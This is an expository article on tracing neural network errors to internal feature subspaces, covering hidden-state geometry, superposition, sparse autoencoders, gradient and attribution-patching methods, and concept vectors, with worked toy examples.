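# Tracing a neural network's errors to feature subspaces, and whether those subspaces are orthogonal

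## Hidden states, feature directions and the question of blame

Error attribution is the attempt to find what accounts for a neural network's wrong output. One branch examines *features*, the properties that a network represents internally while it computes, such as "this text is in French" or "this word names a capital city". The usual procedure takes a vector that describes how the output went wrong and divides it among the directions or subspaces that represent the features. Whether this division is meaningful depends on the geometry of those subspaces, especially whether they are orthogonal. The relevant work comes from concept-based debugging, gradient attribution and research on the geometry of learned features. Much of it concerns outputs in general, both right and wrong, or geometry alone.

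### What could be responsible

Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". We could attribute the error to the word "Australia", because changing it changes the answer, or to a batch of training documents that mention Sydney far more often than Canberra. We could also attribute it to particular weights, or to the layer from which "Sydney" consistently scored higher than "Canberra". Or we could say that the model represented "largest city" strongly when the prompt required "seat of government". These explanations can all be true at once, and they suggest different repairs.

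Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort existing methods by what they attribute an output to: the input, the training data, or internal components such as neurons, attention heads and layers. They argue that all three groups use much the same techniques. Covering part of an image with a grey square, retraining without one example and disturbing one neuron are all perturbations, and each has a gradient-based counterpart that takes less computation. In that literature, "feature attribution" means attribution to pixels or words of the input, whereas "feature" here means a property that the network represents internally.

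Some work attributes a model's errors (wrong or unwanted outputs) to a layer. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) followed a hallucination through the language model Olmo 2 and identified a "commitment layer", beyond which the wrong answer was irreversible. But a layer holds many features at once, so knowing the layer doesn't show which of them caused the error. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) comes closer to blaming a feature. It examined wrong solutions to synthetic grade-school maths problems and traced most of them to internal states that wrongly marked a quantity as ready to compute. The researchers could detect some of these mistakes before the model had written its first step.

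### Hidden states and some plane geometry

A *hidden state* is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a network holds at one layer for one input. A language model has a separate hidden state for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small model with a layer of 512 neurons, so the hidden state there is a list of 512 numbers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, whose hidden states each contain fewer than 5,000 numbers.

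Most current language models are transformers, which build up their hidden states by addition. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then computes an output from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. The vector after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. Layer 5's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

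In two dimensions, a hidden state *h* can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point such as (3, 4), which gives it a length of 5. The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When one of the vectors has length 1 (a *unit vector*), the dot product measures how far the other extends in its direction. Here, *h* extends 3 along the horizontal unit vector (1, 0) and 4.8 along the unit vector *u* = (0.8, 0.6). Dividing a dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the *cosine* of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (*orthogonal*), and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine of the angle between *h* and *u* is 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction.

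A *subspace* is a flat set of points through the origin, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The *orthogonal projection* of a vector onto a subspace is the point in the subspace nearest to the vector's tip. On paper, it can be found by dropping a perpendicular from the tip to the line. For *h* and the line along *u*, that point is 4.8 times *u*, or (3.84, 2.88). The remainder, (−0.84, 1.12), is perpendicular to *u*. The arithmetic is the same in 4,000 dimensions, but far more nearly perpendicular vectors fit there than can fit on paper.

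### Features as directions

The step from arrows to meanings rests on a hypothesis, the *linear representation hypothesis*, according to which a network represents features as directions. Its best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". To borrow an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a network might likewise have a direction for furriness, and the further a hidden state reaches along it, the more strongly the network registers fur. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the idea as a sum:

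h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Each *w* is the vector for one feature, and each *x* is how strongly that feature is present. A *feature direction* is the unit vector along *w*. The features may be complicated, non-linear functions of the input, but the hidden state has to be a linear function of their strengths.

Researchers disagree about how well real networks fit this equation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75% of king-and-queen analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. In support of the equation, raising the activation of a single direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet steered its text towards the Golden Gate Bridge. In another study, researchers trained linear *probes*, simple classifiers that take hidden states as input, on a model of games of Othello,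 a board game. The probes told black discs from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told "mine" from "yours" with 99%. The model had directions for a different feature from the one the researchers had first looked for. Dividing the blame for an error among features therefore requires choosing a list of features first, and a poor choice can hide directions that the model does have.

Some features do not fit on a single line. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle in the hidden states of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A circle needs a plane, which is one reason to work with a *feature subspace*, the span of one or more feature directions (every vector one can build by scaling and adding them), treated as a unit. Lee and colleagues count such circles as evidence against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a linear direction.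 They regard the weak form, which holds that some features are linear directions, as nearly impossible to refute. They think one can test the hypothesis only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

The literature often conflates the claim that a linear probe can recover a feature from the hidden state with the claim that later computation uses that feature to produce the output. Blaming a feature for an error requires evidence for the second claim. If a probe finds "largest city" in the hidden state just before the model wrongly names "Sydney" as Australia's capital, the feature may have caused the error, but only an experiment that alters the feature and checks the answer can provide stronger evidence.

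### Why not blame single neurons?

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Tracing errors would be simpler if every neuron stood for one feature, since neurons are easy to list and their axes are orthogonal by construction.

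Neurons can be polysemantic even when the features do not overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. If two features lie on the two axes of a plane, one per neuron, and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, but the feature directions remain orthogonal and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity. Under the loss function normally used to train language models, a lone neuron that fires for two of four mutually exclusive features achieves a lower loss (about 0.7) than one that fires for only one (about 0.8).

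*Superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions, makes error attribution harder. A plane has room for only two orthogonal directions, so a third feature must overlap at least one of the others. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When most features were present most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the networks began to store extra features, but this caused *interference*, a false reading along one direction produced by other active features that overlap it. If five directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. A neighbour at full strength then gives the same reading as the feature itself at about a third of full strength. The trade-off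 is far better in high-dimensional spaces, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

Networks can tolerate interference partly because they can filter it. Shi and colleagues analyse two features that share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough that they seldom occur together. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Projection onto a direction is also a linear readout, so a method that assigns blame by projection includes interference that a ReLU would filter out. It is less certain how much of this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what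 to generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and a second kind of error

The features of a trained network are not labelled, so researchers have to estimate them, often with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few directions at a time. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an *encoder* multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds fixed offsets and sets negative results to zero, which leaves one activation for each candidate feature. A *decoder* multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, a unit vector, and adds the results to form the reconstruction. Training penalises the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. It also penalises the total activation, which makes the autoencoder sparse by pushing most activations to zero on any given input. The full set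 of learned directions is the *dictionary*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion hidden states from their 512-neuron layer, and they studied one of 4,096 most closely. At most 512 directions can be mutually orthogonal in that space, so most of the 4,096 must overlap with others.

An SAE never reconstructs hidden states exactly, and researchers also use "error" for the difference, the hidden state minus its reconstruction. This *reconstruction error* is not necessarily connected to a *model error*. The language model may correctly answer "Canberra" even when the SAE reconstructs its hidden state badly, or wrongly answer "Sydney" when the reconstruction is almost perfect.

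The part of a hidden state that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct can contribute to a network's mistakes. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the hidden state predicted between 15 and 72% of the variance in this reconstruction error, depending on the SAE. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Replacing the original hidden states with their reconstructions also raised the language model's loss, so the missing part had mattered to the output. Training SAEs on a narrower range of text may reduce the problem. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller reconstruction error, with less linear structure in it, than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. An attribution limited to the features in an SAE's dictionary assigns no blame to the reconstruction error, even when the cause of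 the wrong answer lies there.

### Two questions

The obvious way to divide a model error among features is by projection onto each feature subspace in turn, but this can count part of a vector twice if the subspaces aren't orthogonal. Projected onto the horizontal and vertical axes, the arrow *h* from the graph paper has components of length 3 and 4, whose squares add up to 25, the square of its whole length. If *u* replaces the vertical axis, the squares are 9 and about 23, which add up to about 128% of the squared length because *u* overlaps with the horizontal axis and the two projections count part of *h* twice.

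Whether such shares of blame mean anything depends on how separate the network's features are, as well as on the method. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that when feature directions are orthogonal, one feature can be changed without affecting the others, but that in practice "orthogonality is rarely perfect".

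## The error signal at a hidden layer

The *error signal* is the vector that researchers divide among features to estimate how much each contributed to a wrong answer. It has as many entries as the hidden state, so researchers can compare it with feature directions or project it onto them. It may be a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the hidden state, or a difference between the hidden states of two runs.

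### The gradient of the loss

At its last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state *h* by an output matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of *h* with a token's row is that token's score, or *logit*, written z. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The usual training loss, *cross-entropy*, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token *c*:

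L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σ exp(z_v)

The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number it depends on. Take the logits first. The slope of the log-sum term with respect to the logit z_v is exp(z_v) divided by the total, which is the probability p_v. The term −z_c contributes a further −1, but only for the correct token. The slope for each logit is therefore p_v − y_v, where y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Since each logit is the dot product of *h* with a row W_v, the chain rule multiplies each slope by that row and adds up the results:

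g = Σ (p_v − y_v) W_v = Wᵀ(p − y)

*From Projection to Prediction* (2025) uses the same sum to train language models without storing the logits. The sum adds each wrong token's row, weighted by the probability the model gave that token, and subtracts the correct token's row, weighted by one minus its probability.

Consider a toy model with a two-dimensional hidden state and three tokens, A, B and C, whose output rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). B is correct, but the hidden state is (−0.69, −1.95), which gives the tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Then p − y is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and

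g = 0.7 × (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 1) = (0.8, −0.7)

The gradient's first entry is positive and its second is negative, so the loss would rise if the first coordinate of the hidden state increased slightly and fall if the second did. The gradient g points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it fastest. A step of (−0.08, 0.07), a tenth of −g, lowers the loss from 1.61 to 1.50.

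The signs work the same way for feature directions. When a model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, a positive dot product between *g* and the "largest city" direction means that strengthening that feature would make "Canberra" less likely. But the gradient does not show whether the feature was active, and a model can be highly sensitive to a feature that played no part in the mistake.

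The multiplication by Wᵀ discards part of p − y when the vocabulary is larger than the hidden state. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured this loss in models from five families, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, using 10,000 web documents. The discarded part had 95 to 99% of the length of the full logit gradient, and they argue that losing it makes training inefficient. This matters much less for attribution, because *g* is still the exact slope of the loss at the hidden state. The discarded part describes changes to the logits that no change to the hidden state could produce. In the toy model, C's logit is always the sum of the other two, so no hidden state can raise A's and B's logits while lowering C's. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) tests Godey and Artzi's claim about training and points out that the discarded part still trains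 the output matrix.

### Earlier layers

*Backpropagation* carries the gradient to earlier layers by repeating the chain rule. If the hidden state after layer k+1 depends on the one after layer k, then

g_k = Jᵀ g_(k+1)

Here J is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of slopes of each entry of the later hidden state with respect to each entry of the earlier one. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so g_k equals g_(k+1) plus a term for what the layer computes from its input.

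Suppose the toy model's last layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first. The gradient before that layer is then (0.8, −0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8), or (0.8, −0.3). Raising the second coordinate still lowers the loss, but by less, because the layer adds half of the increase to the first coordinate, which raises the loss. In a real transformer, attention also lets a hidden state affect later tokens, and the gradient sums its effects through all of them. One backward pass gives the gradient at every layer and token. The gradient differs between layers, so tracing an error to features found at layer 10 requires the gradient at layer 10.

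Unlike the toy model, real transformers usually normalise the final hidden state, rescaling it to a standard length before applying *W*, which contributes another Jacobian. Lengthening the hidden state then has no effect on the output, so the gradient has no component along the hidden state, as Nanda shows in *Attribution Patching*.

### Other signals

Suppose a slightly different prompt produces the hidden state (−1.69, 1.05) in the toy model, and B then has probability 0.80. There are now three candidates for the error signal.

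| Signal | Value in the toy model | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | (0.8, −0.7) | The failed run and the right answer | Which small changes would make the right answer less likely? |
| Gradient of the wrong logit minus the right logit | (1, −1) | The failed run, the right answer and one wrong answer | Which small changes would favour this wrong answer over the right one? |
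| Successful hidden state minus failed hidden state | (−1, 3) | A second run in which the model succeeds | How did the hidden state differ when the model got it right? |

The gradient of the logit difference at the last layer is the wrong token's output row minus the right token's. It ignores all other tokens, whereas the loss gradient includes every token. When the model is almost certain of one wrong answer, the two gradients are nearly equal. As the right answer's probability approaches 1, the loss gradient shrinks towards zero, but the gradient of the logit difference does not. Nanda prefers the logit difference partly because it cancels out shared computation. For example, if a sentence calls for one of two names, whatever leads the model to expect a name should raise both logits about equally, leaving their difference almost unchanged. The logit difference is less suitable when many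 wrong answers have similar logits, since it includes only one of them.

The difference between hidden states involves no gradient, so it includes everything that changed between the runs, even changes that don't affect the answer. As defined here, it points from the failure towards the success, so its sign is opposite to that of both gradients, which point towards a worse answer.

### Choosing a reference run

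The difference depends on which successful run one picks. For the Sydney mistake, one could use "The capital of New Zealand is", if the model answers "Wellington". The difference would then include everything the model represents differently about the two countries. A reworded question about Australia would keep the country fixed but change the phrasing.

Researchers face the same choice in *activation patching*, which copies part of the internal state from one run into another and lets the network finish its computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows where the model stores the language, while patching from a prompt about the Louvre shows where it handles the landmark. Neither comparison will find components that behave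 the same way in both runs, even if the answer depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploration and a wide range of prompts for confirming a hypothesis.

Copying a component from the successful run into the failed one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the right answer needs two features and both are wrong in the failed run. Repairing only one doesn't restore the answer, but spoiling only one in the successful run breaks it. If either feature is enough on its own, repairing one restores the answer and spoiling one has no effect. A researcher who runs only one of the tests can therefore miss a feature that matters.

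Zhang and Nanda found little consensus on methods or hyperparameters when they reviewed the field in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. An attribution of an error is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reference run and the quantity being explained.

### Gradient times change

A gradient shows what the output is sensitive to, and a difference shows what changed. Their dot product combines the two. For a measure M, such as the loss, and a change δ in the hidden state, the *first-order estimate* is

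M(h + δ) − M(h) ≈ ∇M · δ

where ∇M is the gradient of M at *h*. The estimate treats the rest of the network as if it were a straight line with the slope found at *h*. Because a dot product is a sum, one can split it among the coordinates of the hidden state or, with further conditions, among feature subspaces.

In the toy model, the estimated change in the logit difference is (1, −1) · (−1, 3) = −4. This is exact because the logits are linear functions of the last hidden state. For the loss, the estimate is (0.8, −0.7) · (−1, 3) = −2.9, but the true change is −1.39. The estimate would take the loss from 1.61 to below zero, which is impossible for cross-entropy.

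Nanda introduced *attribution patching*, which uses this formula to approximate activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, whereas attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimated that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 when testing every attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. Larger models need the approximation more because they have more components to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the approximation from components to the connections between them.

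Nanda compared the estimates with true effects in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The approximation was good for single attention heads and most layer outputs, but bad for the whole residual stream, which is the hidden state itself. A linear estimate is most accurate for small changes, and replacing an entire hidden state is a large one. One feature's part of the hidden state is usually smaller, which gives some reason to expect better estimates for single features than for the whole vector.

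### Saturation and curvature

First-order estimates can also miss important components altogether. Softmax and similar functions have a slope close to zero at their extremes, which researchers call *saturation*. In the toy model, the first-order estimate of how much the loss rises when moving from the successful hidden state to the failed one is 0.35, while the actual rise is 1.39.

Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives in attention, where a head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token has a slope near zero. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the straight-line approximation only for the rest of the network. They also found false negatives in components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers, because a small error in either estimate can then make the total look negligible. To counter this,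 they recompute the gradient several times, blocking a different layer each time, and average the sizes of the results.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat the problem more generally. They divide the error of the estimate into a curvature term and a remainder:

true change − ∇M · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of the gradient's slopes. An extra backward pass gives Hδ without building the whole matrix. In the toy model, the curvature term is 1.445, so the corrected estimate is −2.9 + 1.445, or −1.455, close to the true −1.39.

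Most of the curvature that affects the estimate comes from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the patched component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting it.

The errors reported here are for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the full range of effects. On sentences of the John-and-Mary kind, a single correction reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 8%, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 4%. For Pythia-410M, the change was too large for one step, so a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%. When models had to complete facts, the gains were much smaller: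 five steps reduced the error from 53% to 49% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 61% to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. These poor results are the more relevant ones for mistakes like "Sydney", which also concern facts.

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate to get a warning score. In the toy model, the score is 0.50 and the true error is 0.52 times the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that inaccurate.

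### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the gradient at one end with an average along the whole path between the two states. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) write this as a sum in *Matryoshka Attribution*. They compute the gradient at several points on a straight line between the states, average the gradients and multiply by the total change in state. Using the midpoints of five equal segments, the estimate for the toy model is −1.39, which matches the true change to two decimal places. Saturation at one end distorts the estimate less because the average includes the steep part in between.

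Using more points takes more compute. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten points for every attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models of 8 billion parameters or more. The intermediate points are also blends of two hidden states, and may not match the hidden state produced by any actual prompt.

Shares that add up to the right total can still be wrong individually. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about linear attribution methods whose shares add up to the total change, such as integrated gradients. According to the theorem, such a method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes. Arora and colleagues instead train a mask that ranks components by how much they help to preserve the output. On a public benchmark, this method outperformed integrated gradients and every other baseline they tuned.

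### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang published a correction that takes less compute, called Guided-AP. It measures the effects of a few components exactly by activation patching and uses the results to adjust the estimates for the rest. A component's *residual* is the difference between its true effect and its first-order estimate. This is an error in the attribution, separate from the model's wrong answer and from an SAE's reconstruction error.

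For a single prompt, the method works on one layer of neurons at a time and makes up to 256 exact measurements. It first ranks the neurons by the size of their estimated effects, divides them into eight equal groups and samples 64 neurons evenly from the groups. It then uses the sample's median residual to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. It uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates, and replaces those estimates with the exact effects. Using the median keeps a few extreme cases from distorting the correction. For example, residuals of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 give a correction of 0.03, whereas their mean is 0.15.

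The approach works when most residuals on a prompt have the same sign and similar sizes. The comparison method used the same computing time to measure only the largest estimates and left the others uncorrected. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on John-and-Mary sentences, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. The reductions were 11 to 24% for Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% for Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are 1% of a layer.

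The median residual must come from the pilot sample. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings, because those neurons were not representative of the others.

The absolute gains are modest. In a smaller comparison on factual completion, plain attribution patching had a total error of 1.83% of the layer's total effect. Measuring the neurons with the largest estimates reduced this to 1.73%, and Guided-AP reduced it to 1.23% in about the same time, 1.3 seconds per layer. Applying the curvature correction to 256 neurons took 18.7 seconds and left an error of 1.76%. Measuring every neuron took 53 seconds. These percentages are averages over whole layers of neurons, so they can't be compared with Zhang and Wang's figures for the five most influential components.

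Guided-AP can also use measurements from one set of prompts to correct its estimates on another. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts per task, in each of two Qwen models. They then added each measured head's mean residual to its average estimate on new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. The method had measured heads mainly where their estimates were large, and their residuals there were probably not typical. Where the correction helped, the analysis had to cover roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saved computation.

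All of these tests compare pairs of controlled prompts, and none starts from naturally occurring model mistakes. They show how accurately one can estimate a component's effect, whether or not the model's answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested neurons and attention heads but left SAE features, for which exact measurement requires the most computation, to future work.

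## How feature subspaces are found

To divide an error signal among features, researchers first need a subspace for each one. They can derive these subspaces from labelled examples, a model's right and wrong answers, whatever most affects the output, or patterns in the hidden states alone. Some methods make the subspaces orthogonal whether or not the network's own features are.

### Labelled examples

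*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes how to find a direction for a concept, such as stripes, in an image classifier. A researcher collects photos of striped objects and a set of random photos, records the hidden state for each photo at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The linear classifier's boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet in many dimensions, and the *concept activation vector* (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to it. The dot product of the CAV with the gradient of an output with respect to the hidden state measures how sensitive that output is to stripes.

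A *difference of means* can be computed without a classifier. The researcher averages the hidden states of examples with the concept and subtracts the average for examples without it. Such vectors are common in *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. According to Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, a steering method called Contrastive Activation Addition makes the vector more reliable by averaging the differences over many pairs of contrasting prompts.

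Both kinds of vector can mix concepts that often occur together. Suppose a network that processes faces represents smiling along (1, 0) and an open mouth along (0, 1). Half of the faces smile, and 80% of the smiling faces have open mouths, compared with 20% of the others. The average smiling face is at (1, 0.8) and the average unsmiling face is at (0, 0.2), so the difference of means for smiling is (1, 0.6). The same arithmetic gives (0.6, 1) for an open mouth. These two vectors have a cosine of 0.88, even though the network's own directions are orthogonal.

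In general, if feature 1 has the vector w₁ and feature 2 has the vector w₂, the difference of means for feature 1 is

d₁ = w₁ + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] w₂ + …

The bracket is the difference in how often feature 2 occurs with and without feature 1, here 0.8 − 0.2. Every other correlated feature adds a similar term.

A classifier can avoid some of this mixing. In the example so far, the first coordinate separates smiling from unsmiling faces perfectly, so a classifier doesn't need the second. Real hidden states also vary for other reasons, and the mouth then provides extra evidence about the smile. Linear discriminant analysis is a classifier that accounts for the spread within each group. If each coordinate has independent noise with a variance of 0.16, it gives directions proportional to (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1). Their cosine is 0.55, lower than 0.88 but still far from zero.

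*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports the same pattern in trained CAVs. "High cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" often occurred together in the training data, and their CAVs were very similar. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this *concept entanglement* and notes that a sensitivity score for one concept then includes the effect of another. In the face example, suppose the loss depends only on the mouth, so that its gradient is (0, 1). The difference of means for smiling, scaled to length 1, is (0.86, 0.51). Its dot product with the gradient is 0.51, so smiling gets a nonzero score even though changing the smile alone would not change the loss.

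One remedy is to choose examples in which open mouths are equally common with and without a smile, which makes the bracketed term in the formula zero. Using pairs of prompts that differ in only one concept has the same effect. Both methods require the researcher to know which other concepts to keep constant.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* instead trains the CAVs with a penalty that increases as the cosines between different CAVs move away from zero. If the penalty has too much weight, training tends to produce random orthogonal directions that no longer match their concepts. The penalty also pushes the CAVs apart when the network's own directions overlap.

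### Right and wrong runs

Li and colleagues, in work from May 2026, use no concept labels. They need to know only whether the model's final answer was right. For each training problem, they sample up to eight solutions from a language model and keep the problem if at least one solution is right and at least one is wrong. They then average the output of each attention head over all the tokens in the right solutions, do the same for the wrong ones, and subtract:

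δᵢ = (average for wrong solutions to problem i) − (average for right solutions to problem i)

Each problem therefore gives one difference vector per head. For each head, a singular value decomposition, the calculation behind principal component analysis (PCA), finds the few orthogonal directions that account for most of the squared length of its difference vectors. Those directions span the head's *error subspace*.

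Applying PCA directly to the outputs from wrong solutions would mostly find differences between problems. Suppose a head's average output is (10, 0) for right solutions to a geometry problem and (−10, 0) for right solutions to an algebra problem. For wrong solutions, the averages are (10, 1) and (−10, 1). The wrong solutions vary mainly in the first coordinate, which reflects the subject of the problem. Subtracting each problem's average for right solutions from its average for wrong solutions leaves (0, 1) in both cases, the change that accompanies the mistake.

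Subtracting the averages removes only what the right and wrong solutions have in common. The averages cover whole solutions, including whatever follows a mistake, such as implausible numbers or extra steps. The error subspace may therefore contain effects of mistakes as well as causes. It also represents errors in general, so it can't show whether a particular feature, such as "largest city", caused a mistake.

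To test whether the subspaces contain information about mistakes, Li and colleagues built them from 70% of a set of maths problems and used them to score solutions to the other 30%. The score measures how far a head's output is from the average output for correct solutions, measured within that head's error subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only a few heads gave a useful signal. They highlighted heads with an AUROC above 0.65. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 0.65 is a modest signal.

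They then used the subspaces to correct the model as it generated text. Whenever a selected head's score exceeded a threshold, they removed the part of its output that lay in the error subspace. This raised Llama's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 47.8% to 53.0%, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap (42.8 to 51.6% and 48.6 to 57.4%). Removing that part only partially raised accuracy less, to between 49.2% and 50.2%. In Gemma-4-E4b-it, accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points, but an older method that steers along a fixed direction raised it by 3.2 points.

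In another experiment, Li and colleagues wanted a model to write valid molecular formulas for molecules likely to bind to a protein. They built one error subspace for validity and another for binding, and the selection procedure chose different attention heads for each. The two corrections therefore applied to different vectors and did not directly interfere, but this provides no evidence that two error subspaces within the same head would be orthogonal.

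### Relevance to the output

Hidden states can vary widely along a direction that has no effect on the output. PCA would rank such a direction highly because it considers only the variation. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, also take account of how the network responds. They define the *relevance* of a subspace as

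R = (Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)

Here *a* is the hidden state and *c* describes the network's response to it. The columns of U are orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace, so Uᵀa and Uᵀc are the coordinates of *a* and *c* within it. An existing attribution method supplies *c*. If that method multiplies the gradient by the hidden state, *c* is the gradient. Chormai and colleagues use *layer-wise relevance propagation* in most of their experiments. This method starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons in each layer according to their contributions. A neuron's entry in *c* is its share of the score divided by its activation.

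*Principal relevant component analysis* (PRCA) finds the subspace of a chosen size with the highest average relevance. This subspace is spanned by the eigenvectors of the average of *acᵀ* + *caᵀ* that have the largest eigenvalues. Suppose *a* is (3, 1) for one hidden state and (−3, 1) for another, and the output responds only to the second coordinate, so *c* is (0, 1) for both. PCA gives the horizontal axis, because the states vary along it. PRCA gives the vertical axis, because the average matrix has a 2 in its lower right corner and zeros elsewhere.

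Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on image classifiers by removing patches of an image, starting with those the explanation ranked as most relevant. The class score falls faster when the explanation is better, so lower values on their measure are better. For VGG16 and 50 classes of objects, the value was 5.36 for a single PRCA direction, 7.92 for the leading PCA direction and 9.28 for a random one. The PRCA direction also beat the whole hidden state, at 5.97, perhaps because the projection leaves out some evidence against the class, but it did so in only two of the six combinations of classifier and attribution method.

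A second method, *disentangled relevant subspace analysis* (DRSA), divides the whole space into several subspaces, four in the main tests. It aims to make each subspace highly relevant to some images. For each subspace, it takes the root mean square of the positive relevance scores, which favours a few high scores over many middling ones. Scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 2, while four scores of 1 give 1. It then combines the subspaces' values in a way that favours balance. Values of 2 and 2 give a total of 2, while 4 and 0 give only 1. The algorithm starts with a random set of orthogonal directions, then alternates between improving this total and making the directions orthogonal again. It can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one.

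Because the subspaces are orthogonal and together fill the space, the sum of all the matrices U_kU_kᵀ is the identity matrix. The relevance scores therefore add up to the total:

R₁ + … + R_K = aᵀ(U₁U₁ᵀ + … + U_KU_Kᵀ)c = aᵀc

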